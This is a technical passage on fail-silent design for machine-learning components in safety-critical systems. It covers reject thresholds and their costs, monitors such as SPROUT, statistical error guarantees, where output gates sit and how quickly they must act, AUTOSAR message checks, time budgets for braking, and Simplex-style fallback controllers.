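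Counting costs can change which model looks best. *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers for detecting failures, intrusions and errors, and found that costs often favoured a different classifier than the standard measures did. On the network data, Khokhar and colleagues also tested logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with the 0.8 threshold applied to its own probabilities. It let through wrong outputs on only 1.7% of inputs, compared with 2.5% for the monitored forest, but it withheld 62.1% of its outputs, and 4.5% of those it delivered were wrong, compared with 3.2% for the forest. Its total cost is lower than the forest's only if an error costs roughly 50 times as much as an omission, and at that ratio delivering nothing would have an even lower total cost.

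### Why one threshold does not suit every model

Results at the 0.8 threshold varied widely between models. The table shows some of Khokhar and colleagues' results, as percentages, on three datasets: the network traffic, measurements from a metro train with air and oil leaks, and records of errors in software services.

| Data and model | Check | Errors before | Errors after | Withheld | Alarms justified |
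|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, random forest | input and output | 12.3 | 2.5 | 22.3 | 43.9 |
| Network, decision tree | output | 12.3 | 12.3 | 0 | none raised |
| Network, logistic regression | output | 24.5 | 1.7 | 62.1 | 36.7 |
| Metro train, random forest | input | 12.6 | almost 0 | 12.6 | 99.6 |
| Metro train, logistic regression | output | 15.0 | 13.2 | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| Software errors, random forest | input and output | 6.2 | 1.4 | 9.2 | 52.3 |

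The decision tree gave every answer a probability of 1, so the 0.8 threshold rejected none of them, although about one in eight was wrong. Logistic regression's probabilities were much more spread out on the network data, and the threshold rejected more than half of its outputs. On the metro data, the same threshold rejected only 5.6% of the outputs from the same type of model, and most of the wrong outputs still passed.

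Chow's rule requires the true probability of an error, and a model's estimate may be far from it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice. It also cites studies in which another method did better on real data. For a yes-or-no question, that method tries pairs of cut-offs, one for each answer, on labelled data and keeps the pair with the lowest total cost. The scores then only have to rank the outputs well and need not be accurate probabilities.

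The input check on the metro data came close to rejecting all the wrong outputs and no others. The researchers had left oil leaks out of the training data, and these made up about 12% of the test data, nearly the same as the forest's error rate of 12.6%. Almost all of the forest's errors were therefore probably oil leaks that it misclassified as normal operation. The check did well because it rejected every oil-leak input, which suggests that these inputs looked quite unlike anything else in the data. Khokhar and colleagues do not say how they trained the check, so it is hard to judge whether it would do as well on another unknown fault.

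When there are only two possible answers, a detector this good makes silence almost unnecessary, because engineers could reverse the answers it rejects. The researchers trained another classifier to combine the answers and rejections of several monitored models, and it reached almost perfect accuracy on the metro data. A monitor is more useful on problems where the right answer to a rejected input remains unknown.

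When Khokhar and colleagues tested image networks on photographs of flowers, faces and food, again with some altered pictures in the test data, the two checks' results were reversed. On average, a second network that checked an image classifier's inputs withheld 3.2% of the classifier's outputs and left errors on 18.1% of the inputs. The 0.8 threshold on the same classifier's probabilities withheld 32.7% and cut the errors to 5.1%, but the share of inputs with a correct output fell to 62.2%. On the flower pictures, about 30% to 40% of the threshold's alarms were justified, so an error there has to be 2.5 to 3.3 times as harmful as an omission for the threshold to break even.

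### Monitors that learn when to reject

Engineers can train a classifier to decide from several scores whether to reject an output, instead of choosing a threshold for one score. SPROUT, a monitor that Zoppi and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this. It needs the model's inputs and output probabilities but no access to the model's internal calculations.

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, tested SPROUT, a monitor that accepts or rejects a classifier's outputs, on 31 tabular datasets and four image datasets. SPROUT uses nine measures of uncertainty. Some use the model's probabilities, some compare the input with the training data, and others check whether additional classifiers agree with the model. For tabular data, a random forest of 30 trees then decides whether to accept or reject the output.

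This forest takes only the uncertainty measures as input, so the researchers could train it on one set of problems and use it on another. They ran nine classifiers on 26 tabular datasets and recorded which outputs were wrong, producing more than 13 million training examples. They tested the monitor on the five datasets they had held back, and repeated the procedure with five different choices of test data.

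SPROUT did best with logistic regression on a set of network attacks. The model alone was wrong on 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT withheld 22.64% of the outputs and left no errors, so almost every output it rejected was wrong. On food photographs, it cut the errors of AlexNet, an older image network, from 16.7% to 3.3%, a detection coverage of about 80%. It also caught nearly all the errors on a set of small photographs of objects and animals, with few rejections, but it removed only a small part of the errors on the flower and face pictures.

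When SPROUT monitored TabNet, a neural network, on another set of network attacks, it withheld about as many outputs as TabNet got wrong, but many errors still got through. Both counts include the errors SPROUT caught, so there must have been about one false alarm for every missed error. A rejection rate that matches the error rate therefore does not show that a monitor is rejecting the right outputs.

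SPROUT depends heavily on other classifiers. In the image version, agreement with five other networks accounted for 48% of the weight in the decision, and the two measures based on the model's own probabilities for 33%. Running the extra classifiers makes each output take about four times as long on tabular data and five times as long on images, which may be too slow for a car or an aircraft. The classifiers SPROUT uses also include boosted decision trees, which are usually much stronger on tabular data than logistic regression, the model in SPROUT's best result. When a checker is that much better than the model it checks, engineers may do better to use the checker as the model.

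SPROUT learned from millions of examples. Carvalho (2023), in *Safety Monitoring for Machine Learning in Critical Applications*, a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, shows what a project with one small data set can expect. He built five monitors that withhold a model's output when they suspect an error, and tested them on nine data sets, most of them medical, with between 200 and 1,461 records each. Three were classifiers trained to predict the model's errors. The fourth measured how close an input lay to the boundary between two answers, and the fifth measured how far it lay from clusters of the training data.

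The classifiers needed examples of errors on data outside the model's training set. Carvalho therefore used 40% of each collection to train the model and another 40% to train the monitor, which left 20% for testing. He then set each threshold to catch as many errors as possible while rejecting at most 15% of the correct outputs.

The best monitor for a support vector machine caught 49% of the errors on average, and the best for a small neural network caught 53%. In both cases, slightly less than half of the alarms were justified. The accuracy of the delivered outputs rose by five to six percentage points. The monitor that measured distance from the training data caught only 10% to 14% of the errors, partly because some models made many of their mistakes near the middle of a cluster. The boundary monitor could work very well, but it failed completely on the liver disease data, where the support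 vector machine gave every patient the same answer and there was no boundary to measure.

Averages over such small tests are unreliable. In the breast-cancer data, the neural network made a single error on 114 test cases. One monitor caught it, so its detection coverage was 100%, and the accuracy of the delivered outputs rose from 99.1% to 100%. But the monitor raised 15 alarms, 14 of which withheld a correct diagnosis. It is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis is more than 15 times as harmful as a missing one. That may well be true of cancer, but a reader who sees only the two accuracy figures would not know that this judgement is needed.

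### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

None of these experiments shows how many errors to expect in future delivered outputs. In the 2025 experiments, Khokhar and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold after looking at the results, and Carvalho's three-way split left no separate data for choosing a threshold. When someone tries many thresholds on the same data and keeps the best, that threshold's result is probably partly due to chance.

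Statisticians avoid this by holding back a further set of labelled examples, the calibration data, and using it only to choose the threshold. Research on selective classification, meaning classification by a model that may decline to answer, uses such data to limit the error rate among the answers that the model does give. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which applies the method to image classifiers, follows these steps:

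1. Fix the model, the detector's score and a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration outputs it accepts, *m*, and the errors among them, *k*.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate among accepted outputs. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the value that a Beta(*k* + 1, *m* − *k*) distribution stays below with probability 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the accepted risk that the limit is too low.
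4. Among the thresholds whose limit is low enough, choose the one that accepts the most calibration outputs.

If a threshold accepts 800 outputs and five are wrong, the observed error rate is about 0.6%, but with *δ* = 0.05 the upper limit is about 1.3%. The limit is higher because the sample may have contained unusually few errors. If none of the accepted outputs is wrong, the limit simplifies to 1 − *δ*^(1/*m*). For 250 accepted outputs this is 1.2%, and for 1,000 it is 0.3%. Reaching a limit of one error in 100,000 would require about 300,000 accepted outputs without a single error.

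Trying many thresholds makes the limits less reliable, because each one is another chance for an unsafe threshold to pass by luck. One remedy is to divide the accepted risk of a wrong limit among the thresholds. With 100 candidates, each gets *δ* = 0.0005, and the limit for 1,000 accepted outputs without an error rises from 0.3% to about 0.76%. *ShiftGuard* sets its limits so that all of them hold at once with a probability of at least 95%, which makes it safe to choose a threshold after seeing the results.

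*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar object detection, reviews several related methods. Conformal risk control chooses a setting that keeps the expected value of some error rate, such as the share of missed objects, below a limit. The expected value is an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn, so the setting chosen from one set may give an error rate above the limit. Learn then Test chooses a setting that keeps the error rate below the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%. This guarantee is more useful for a safety case because the engineers have only one calibration set and need to know how far to trust it.

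A single limit on the overall error rate may also hide the dangerous errors. A pedestrian detector can miss a person or report one who is not there, and if most frames show an empty road, its overall error rate can be low even when it misses many of the people who appear. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) sets a separate limit for each kind of error. Its method looks for pairs of thresholds that meet both limits with a stated probability, then picks one that withholds as few outputs as possible. In the paper's tests, the method delivered substantially more outputs than versions of Learn then Test.

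These guarantees apply to rates, and *ShiftGuard* states that its guarantee does not apply to individual images. A limit of 1% allows all the errors to fall on one type of image, such as pedestrians in low sun. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each condition, but each condition then needs enough calibration data, and the rarest conditions have the least.

### How a change in the data breaks the guarantee

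The calculation assumes that the calibration examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same population. Consecutive video frames fit this assumption poorly. At ten frames a second, 1,000 consecutive frames cover less than two minutes of driving and provide much less information than 1,000 frames from different journeys.

A more serious problem is that conditions in service differ from those in the calibration data. Suppose that a monitored pedestrian detector delivers a wrong answer on 2% of frames with a pedestrian and on 0.1% of empty frames. If a tenth of the calibration frames contain a pedestrian, the overall error rate is 0.29%. Near a school, where half of the frames might contain one, it rises to 1.05% with the same model and threshold. The separate limits in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* still hold after this kind of change, because each limit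 applies to one class, however common that class is. They are no longer guaranteed if pedestrians look different in the images, for instance because of winter coats or low sun.

If engineers know how the conditions will differ, they can give some calibration examples more weight. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), each example's weight is its probability in service divided by its probability in the calibration data. Suppose that night images make up 5% of 1,000 calibration images but half of the images in service. Each night image then gets a weight of 10 and each day image a weight of about 0.53. The result depends mostly on the 50 night images. By a standard formula, the weighted set is equivalent to only about 190 equally weighted images, so the limit on the error rate is looser. The weights are usually estimates, and the paper notes that a full guarantee would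 also have to account for the errors in them.

Weighting cannot help with a condition that is missing from the calibration data, because there are no examples to weight. In the network experiment, the 0.8 threshold on the random forest's probabilities rejected almost none of the unknown attacks, because the forest classified nearly all of them with high confidence, whether correctly or not. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in image models, and a guarantee calculated on familiar data would not have covered either case.

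Tests run under the same conditions as calibration cannot reveal this problem. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* notes that earlier work applied conformal methods to camera-based object detection with calibration and test data from the same collection. Good results in such a test confirm that the statistical method works as it should, but not that the guarantee will hold on another road or in other weather.

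*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends statistical tests that compare recent inputs with the calibration data, and suggests adapting the model to new conditions while it runs. Adaptation may restore some accuracy, but engineers chose the threshold for the unadapted model, so the old guarantee no longer applies and they need new labelled data. The comparison tests don't change the model, but they need a batch of inputs. They could detect the arrival of winter or a scratched camera lens, but probably not the glare in Yang and Wang's simulated drive, which lasted only a second and a half.

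## Blocking the output: where the gate sits and how fast it must act

After the monitor rejects an output, the gate must withhold it in time, and the next component must detect that an output is missing. In a car, the camera sends an image to the pedestrian network, the network sends a list of objects to the planner, and the planner sends commands to the actuators, which operate the brakes, steering and engine. Engineers can put a gate before the network, between the network and the planner, or in front of the actuators. Its position determines what information the gate has and which errors it can stop.

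### Where the gate can sit

A gate can sit before the network and check each image, so that the network does not run on an image that fails. This would stop a frame saturated by glare. But like any check on the input alone, it passes ordinary images that the network misreads and blocks some damaged images that the network can read. Khokhar and colleagues recommend blocking only images with damage that the particular classifier cannot tolerate, which engineers have to establish by testing.

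A gate between the network and the planner can use the image and the network's features and output, so it can draw on any of the detectors described earlier. It cannot stop errors that arise later, such as a bug in the planner. Yang and Wang ran their monitor alongside the pedestrian network, where it observed the data and published a signal when the network broke a rule. The planner may therefore receive a wrong list before it receives the alarm. The component is fail-silent only if every list passes through the gate, which delays each one by the time the monitor needs. Yang and Wang's monitor used less than 0.1% of the network's processor time, so the delay would be negligible. SPROUT would delay every list until its extra classifiers had run.

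comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, has its gate in front of the actuators. As the company explains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a separate microcontroller called the panda connects openpilot's computer to the car. The panda passes control messages only while the driver has cruise control on, stops as soon as the driver brakes, and limits how quickly the commands can change the car's path. None of these checks depends on the neural network, so they work equally well against a model error, a software bug or a user's modification.

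However, the panda has no information about pedestrians. If the network misses one, the command is to continue at the same speed, which is within every limit. A limit on sharp steering would also block a correct swerve. comma.ai accepts this and tells users never to rely on the car to take an action. A gate in this position can catch some missed objects only if it has its own sensor. In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues propose a monitor that compares the network's commands with readings from simpler sensors just before the actuators.

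### Three forms of silence

Once the gate has rejected an output, it can send nothing, send a message marked as invalid, or repeat the last valid output.

Sending nothing also works when the sender has crashed or lost power. However, the receiver detects the problem only when an expected message fails to arrive, and it cannot distinguish a second of glare from a dead computer or a cut cable.

A message marked invalid arrives on time and can include a reason, but it requires a sender that still works and a receiver that checks the mark. In openpilot's message library, *Source code for cereal.messaging*, every new message is invalid until the sending program marks it as valid, so a programmer who forgets this step causes an omission instead of false data. The receiver, by contrast, treats each source as valid before any message has arrived, which should be changed according to a comment in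 the code. A separate check for recent messages normally covers this gap, but programs can switch it off.

If the gate repeats the last valid output, the planner does not have to react to every withheld frame, and there is a case for doing this over very short periods. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the automated lane keeping rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event.

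The repeated data soon become wrong, though. Suppose the last valid list placed a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead. After half a second at 130 km/h the lorry is 82 metres away, but the list still places it at 100 and omits anyone who has since stepped into the road. If the gate sends the old list with a new timestamp, the receiver cannot detect its age, and the gate has turned an omission into a wrong output. A repeated list must therefore keep the time of the original measurement, and the receiver must discard it once it reaches a fixed age.

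### Why an empty list is not silence

The planner treats an empty list as a clear road, so the message needs a separate field that marks the list as valid or invalid. The planner can then distinguish "nothing there" from "no result".

Removing a single detection creates the same ambiguity. In one of Yang and Wang's runs, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. A gate that removes every detection below 0.8 would have deleted the pedestrian from the detection lists for those frames. The planner would have received valid lists with no pedestrian in them, which is a silent failure caused by the gate.

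Withholding the whole frame avoids this, but the planner then loses every correct detection too, including the car in front. This would happen often in busy scenes. If the monitor rejects 2% of detections, independently of one another, it will reject at least one detection in 18% of frames that contain ten detections (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

A compromise is to keep the doubtful object in the list but mark its type as unknown, or to mark part of the image as unexamined. The planner then needs a rule for such objects and areas, such as treating the space as possibly occupied. If the network misses a pedestrian completely, the list has no entry to mark, so the gate can cover that case only by marking the area as unexamined or withholding the output for the whole frame.

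An empty road also makes it hard to check that the detector works, since a blind detector and a working one produce the same empty list. UNECE requires continuous self-checks, such as confirming that the system has detected at least one object as far away as its declared range since the car started. Such a detection shows that the sensors worked at that moment, but the check would not reveal glare an hour later.

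### How the receiver detects silence

A receiver can detect a missing message only if it knows when to expect one. Many safety-critical systems therefore send messages at a fixed rate, even when nothing has changed. In the railway systems described by Khokhar and colleagues, components exchange data or "I am alive" signals, called heartbeats, in every cycle. If a component sends nothing for many cycles, the system treats it as faulty and moves to a safe state.

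AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, has standardised a more detailed method for cars. Under AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification*, the sender adds a counter and a checksum to each message. The receiver runs a check in every cycle, whether or not a message has arrived, and records one of five results:

- the message is good;
- the checksum does not match, so the message is corrupt;
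- the counter is the same as before, so the message is a repeat;
- no new message has arrived;
- the counter has jumped too far or is otherwise out of sequence.

The receiver then judges the connection by its recent results. Suppose that messages are due every 50 milliseconds and that the receiver requires at least three good results among the last five. The connection becomes invalid at the third missing message, 100 milliseconds after the first. In general, with a window of *N* results, a minimum of *m* good ones and a cycle time *T*, the delay is

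(*N* − *m*) × *T*.

At start-up, the receiver may not use any data until it has received enough good messages. AUTOSAR warns that if either side does not run its part of the protocol regularly, lost and late messages may go undetected.

The counter exposes an old list only if the sender leaves the old counter value in place. If a program copies the last list into a new message, the message gets a new counter value and a matching checksum, so it passes the protocol's checks. The protocol cannot catch the model's errors either, because a list with a missing pedestrian also has a valid checksum. If the gate sends rejected lists as intact messages marked invalid, the receiver can tell that the connection works but the output is unusable. It then needs a timeout only to detect crashes and broken connections.

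A watchdog timer measures how long each run of the model takes and raises an alarm if the result arrives late or suspiciously early. Khokhar and colleagues note that it adds almost no computation and works with any model. It can catch hardware faults, operating-system problems and slowdowns caused by other software, but it misses most wrong answers because they usually take as long to compute as correct ones.

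The time limit is also hard to choose. According to Biondi and colleagues, most software for running neural networks aims for a good average speed and can cause long, unpredictable delays, especially when several networks share a processor. A tight limit would then reject many good outputs, and a generous one would use up time that the fallback needs. Biondi and colleagues propose scheduling the networks so that each has a guaranteed maximum running time, and setting the watchdog by that maximum. Engineers have to adjust the limit whenever the hardware changes.

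### The time budget

The automotive standard ISO 26262 requires the whole sequence, from error to safe reaction, to finish within the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines this interval as the minimum time from a fault in the electronics to a possible hazardous event. AUTOSAR divides the interval into the time to detect the fault and the time to react to it. In a safety document for a family of microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2024) requires checks frequent enough for the chip to detect a fault and reach a safe state within the interval.

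Both ends of the interval are hard to determine for a trained model. A network that misreads a saturated frame has no fault in its electronics, so the standard's definition gives no starting point. Engineers can instead start the interval when the network should have reported the object. The end is uncertain even for ordinary faults, because engineers currently judge subjectively when a situation becomes hazardous, as Jones and colleagues report. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100 based on distance, relative speed, visibility and other factors. In their method, engineers inject a fault, measure how long the score takes to cross a threshold, and use the shortest time they find for each hazard. ISO 26262 also calls for dividing the interval among the parts of the system, but offers very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety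 Development* (2019).

UNECE's rules supply numbers for an example at motorway speed. They permit automated lane keeping at 130 km/h only if the car can detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance that assumes braking at 5 m/s². At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car needs

36.1² / (2 × 5) ≈ 130 metres

to stop. This leaves about 20 metres, which the car covers in 0.54 seconds. The required ranges for lower speeds, down to 80 km/h, also leave roughly half a second.

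Suppose a stationary lorry comes into range just as low sun saturates the camera, and the fallback starts braking immediately, without any information about the lorry. The network, the receiver and the camera all run on 50-millisecond cycles. The times in the table are assumptions, and the last row assumes the car does not slow down until the brakes reach full force.

| Step | Time (ms) | Distance (m) |
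|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next frame | 50 | 1.8 |
| Capture and transfer the image | 40 | 1.4 |
| Run the network | 50 | 1.8 |
| Score the output and block it | 10 | 0.4 |
| Receiver counts three missing messages | 100 | 3.6 |
| Fallback starts and sends a braking command | 50 | 1.8 |
| Brakes reach full force | 200 | 7.2 |
| Total | 500 | about 18 |

The car stops about a metre and a half short of the lorry. If the gate sent a message marked invalid instead of sending nothing, the receiver could react to the first rejected frame and save 100 milliseconds. If the monitor waited for two more rejected frames before the gate blocked anything, the total would rise to 600 milliseconds and the car would hit the lorry.

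A long timeout does more damage. openpilot's message library treats a source as alive until ten message periods pass without a message, which is half a second at 20 messages a second. With that rule, the receiver in the example would react 450 milliseconds after the first missing message instead of 100. If the car could brake no harder than 5 m/s², it would reach the lorry at about 38 km/h. openpilot relies on an attentive driver to brake, so its timeout does not have to fit this time budget, but engineers could not simply copy that timeout into a car that drives itself.

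Some situations leave even less time. UNECE also requires the car to avoid a slower vehicle that cuts into its lane if the time to collision is more than

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the difference in speed. The first term covers braking at 6 m/s², so 0.35 seconds remain for everything else after the vehicle has entered the lane. The rule applies only if the vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, which gives a system that reacts to this movement about a second in total. A system that waits until the vehicle is in the lane has only 350 milliseconds. The sequence in the table would be too slow, even with an invalid message in place of the timeout.

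Biondi and colleagues point out that a late alarm may leave only enough time to bring the system to a safe stop, whereas an earlier one may let it continue operating. They suggest gaining time by simulating the effects of the network's commands in advance, which requires running a second copy of the controller.

### When the gate itself fails

A gate fails open if it lets every output through. The car then drives as usual, and nothing reveals the fault until the model makes an error. Engineers can find this fault by regularly sending the gate a deliberately bad output and checking that the gate blocks it.

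A gate fails closed if it blocks everything. This fault reduces availability, but the receiver detects it within a few cycles and the fallback takes over. Whether the result is safe depends on the rest of the system. comma.ai can write that "doing nothing is always a safe option" because openpilot always has a driver who can take over. A driverless car on a motorway needs another system to steer and brake it to a stop.

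Failing closed is usually the better design, and engineers have to build it in deliberately. According to the documentation of *opendbc*, comma.ai's software for communicating with cars, the panda powers up in a mode that sends nothing to the car, and other software has to select another mode before any command can pass.

If the monitor signals the gate only when it finds an error, a crashed monitor looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong, and the gate stays open. A safer gate passes each output only after receiving a fresh approval for that output. A monitor that has crashed or lost power sends no approvals, so everything stays blocked. The paired processors in classical fail-silent computers work this way, since no message is valid without the second processor's signature.

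The gate must also be simple enough to check thoroughly. comma.ai runs automatic analysis tools on the panda's safety code and checks it against MISRA C, a set of coding rules for safety-critical software. It also runs tests for every supported type of car, which together execute every line of the code. Engineers can do this because the program is small and follows written rules. They could not test a pedestrian-detection network so completely, which is a reason to keep large networks out of the gate where possible.

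A simple gate is of little use if it fails together with the model. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, explain what the general safety standard IEC 61508 requires. Engineers have to look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, and for failures that spread from one part to the other, as when the model's software uses up the memory the gate needs. If they remove these links, they can treat the model as a component without a safety role, but the gate then has to meet the full safety level originally assigned to the model.

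Biondi and colleagues separate the network from the gate with a hypervisor, which lets two operating systems share a computer without interfering with each other. The network runs under a general-purpose system such as Linux, and the gate runs under a small, certified one. Only the certified side is connected to the actuators, so a crash or cyberattack on the network's side cannot directly operate the brakes.

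This isolation limits what the gate can check. The software that operates high-resolution cameras and graphics processors usually exists only for general-purpose systems, so in this design the camera connects only to the network's side. Detectors that read the image or the network's features must run there too, and a fault or an attacker on that side could produce false approvals. The gate can require these detectors' approval, but it should also check the output against a simpler sensor on its own side.

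## What takes over when the model is silent

Blocking a wrong output is enough only if the system can do without that output. A train usually can, because railway engineers can design the brakes to apply when the controller's signal disappears. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, so something has to keep supplying commands. A car on a motorway can stop, but stopping in its lane endangers the vehicles behind it, as the UK government notes in *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests*, a review of automated lane keeping systems (ALKS).

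The fallback's task also depends on how long the silence lasts. In Yang and Wang's simulated glare, the fallback would have had to cover a second and a half. If the camera had failed permanently, it would have had to stop the car without the camera.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is an established way to organise a fallback. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Sha and colleagues in 1994. Its original purpose was to let engineers try a new, complex controller on a safety-critical machine without having to trust it. A trained model poses the same problem, since it may perform very well while nobody can show that it always will.

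The architecture has a high-performance controller, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. It repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The sensors measure the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
2. The high-performance controller works out a command from that state, and the simple controller stands ready with its own.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it had to take over.
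4. If it could, the high-performance controller's command goes to the motors or brakes. If that is about to stop being true, the monitor switches to the simple controller.

The monitor in a Simplex system checks whether the simple controller could still undo the effects of the model's command. If it could, a poor command does no lasting harm, so the monitor does not need to judge whether the command is correct, which is the hard part of all the detectors described so far. The model is not fail-silent in the strict sense, because the monitor lets some of its wrong commands through. Engineers have to verify the simple controller, the monitor and the switch, but not the model.

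### When it is too late to switch

The system must switch to the simple controller before leaving the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which that controller can still keep the system safe.

A car that approaches a stationary obstacle in a straight line shows how to calculate the region. The state consists of the speed *v* and the distance *d* to the obstacle. The simple controller only brakes, with a constant deceleration *b*, and the brakes respond after a delay *τ*. The car can still stop in time if

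*d* > *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car travels 4 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking, so the edge of the region is 44 metres from the obstacle. At half the speed, it is 12 metres away. If the monitor switches at 40 metres instead of 44, the car hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h, even though the simple controller works correctly.

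Even switching at 44 metres is too late for a monitor that checks the state at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the model could accelerate the car at 2 m/s² in the meantime. By the next check, the car would be about 2 metres closer and slightly faster, and would need 44.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to base its decision on where the car could be at the next check, and switch at about 47 metres.

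The region also depends on the road. If the tyres can manage only 3 m/s² in the wet, the car needs 71 metres to stop. Engineers who cannot measure the grip have to assume the wet figure, which underestimates the region on a dry road and makes the monitor take control 27 metres earlier than necessary. If they assume the dry figure, they overestimate the region in the wet, and the monitor will take control too late to prevent a crash.

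### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built this arrangement for two machines. Each used a hypervisor to divide one computer into two isolated sides, as in the design by Biondi and colleagues. The neural network ran on one side. The monitor and the simple controller ran on the other, and only that side could operate the motors.

The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a motor-driven arm. The controller has to keep the rod balanced upright, so silence is no option here, because the rod falls over without commands. Four numbers describe the state *x*: the angles of the rod and the arm, and how fast each is changing. No formula gives the exact recoverable region, so the researchers fitted the largest ellipsoid they could inside it. They expressed it as an index,

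*x*ᵀ*Px*,

where *P* is a 4 × 4 matrix of constants. The index is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor checked it every two milliseconds, and calculating it took less than half a microsecond.

The network had learned to balance the rod in simulation. When the researchers pushed the real pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which brought the rod back near balance, and the network then resumed control.

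The monitor also switched if no fresh command had arrived from the network. This check was needed because the slowest command arrived with only about 24 microseconds to spare in the controller's four-millisecond cycle. Over 10,000 measurements, the round trip to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds.

The evidence for the region itself is weaker. Nesti and colleagues varied the parameters of their pendulum simulation by 5% and sampled points on the edge of the ellipsoid. The simple controller recovered from every point sampled, but they acknowledge that sampling cannot guarantee it always will. Their monitor also used the current state instead of predicting the next one. They left out the prediction because time was short, the ellipsoid was cautious and no experiment had needed it, but they advise other designers to take it into account.

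The second machine was a wheeled rover that had to drive along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its simple controller used only the lidar distances straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. As the rover approached an obstacle, this controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person gave permission to continue.

The researchers tested the rover against three hazards. They made the network's side of the system command almost full speed, about 3 metres per second, towards a wall, and the speed limits stopped the rover in time. They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the stop command followed within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, but the speed limits kept it under control and it finished the course.

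These are individual demonstrations, so they give no failure rate. They also don't test what happens when an obstacle is missed, which is the failure that matters most for a pedestrian detector. The rover used its camera only to read a code at the end of the corridor. Its network and the simple fallback controller steered by the same three lidar distances, so if the lidar had missed an obstacle, both would have driven into it.

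The safety argument for the side limits also depends on the network, which the design is supposed not to rely on. The researchers kept the limits small because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger ones would have caused many needless stops. They argue that small limits suffice because the network never commands more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed this speed limit. The rover did not crash, but one successful run at twice the normal speed is weak evidence that the small side limits are safe.

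### Two or three ways to drive

For a car, the same idea means two complete driving stacks, each containing all the software between the sensors and the controls. In the first, a trained model produces the driving plan. The second plans using rules written by engineers, though it may still use trained networks to recognise objects. This conventional stack can stay on standby until the monitor rejects the learned plan, or it can help check that plan.

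The model and its fallback can run on separate computers, which protects each from the other's faults. Nesti and colleagues object that this duplicates hardware, and that some machines have too little space and power for it. They instead run both on a single computer with a hypervisor, but a failure of the chip or its power supply would disable both.

Comparing two driving plans is harder than comparing the outputs of two identical processors. If a box lies in the road, one driving stack may plan to pass it on the left and the other on the right. Both plans are correct, but their average leads straight into the box. When one plan is wrong, the disagreement does not show which one. A classical pair of processors falls silent when its outputs disagree, but a moving car has to follow some plan. Choosing the more cautious plan often works, but braking hard for an obstacle that does not exist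 can cause a rear-end collision.

A third channel can break the tie. If three channels answer a yes-or-no question and the car follows the majority, it errs only when at least two channels err. If each channel errs independently once in a thousand times, that happens about three times in a million. If the errors are as correlated as those that Gottschalk and colleagues measured, the vote is hardly better than a single channel. Three good plans may also all differ, as in the example of the box, which leaves no majority to follow.

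Engineers can instead give the channels different jobs. A primary channel plans the drive, a checker accepts or rejects the plan, and a fallback supplies another plan if the checker rejects the first. The checker only has to establish that the proposed plan is safe, for example that it stays clear of every known object. It does not have to produce a matching plan.

Suppose the primary plan is dangerous once in a thousand cases, and the checker catches 90% of the dangerous plans and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. Suppose also that the fallback's own plan is dangerous once in a hundred cases, and that all these errors are independent. In a million cases, the checker misses 100 dangerous plans. It hands over to the fallback 10,890 times, and the fallback produces a dangerous plan in about 109 of them. The total is about 209 dangerous plans, compared with 1,000 if the primary plan were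 always used. More than 90% of the handovers are false alarms, so most of the fallback's dangerous plans replace good ones. The fallback therefore has to be reliable in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies.

### When the fallback needs to see

A more basic objection is that the fallback may lack the information it needs. The braking example took the distance to the obstacle as given, but in a real car that distance may come from the network that has just fallen silent. Ferreira and colleagues state that in uncontrolled surroundings only a neural network can find pedestrians in camera images, and that no other method supplies this information. Their other example is a drone that must avoid people when making an emergency landing in a city. A conventional stack's hand-written rules do not help if the stack depends on the same kind of network to recognise people.

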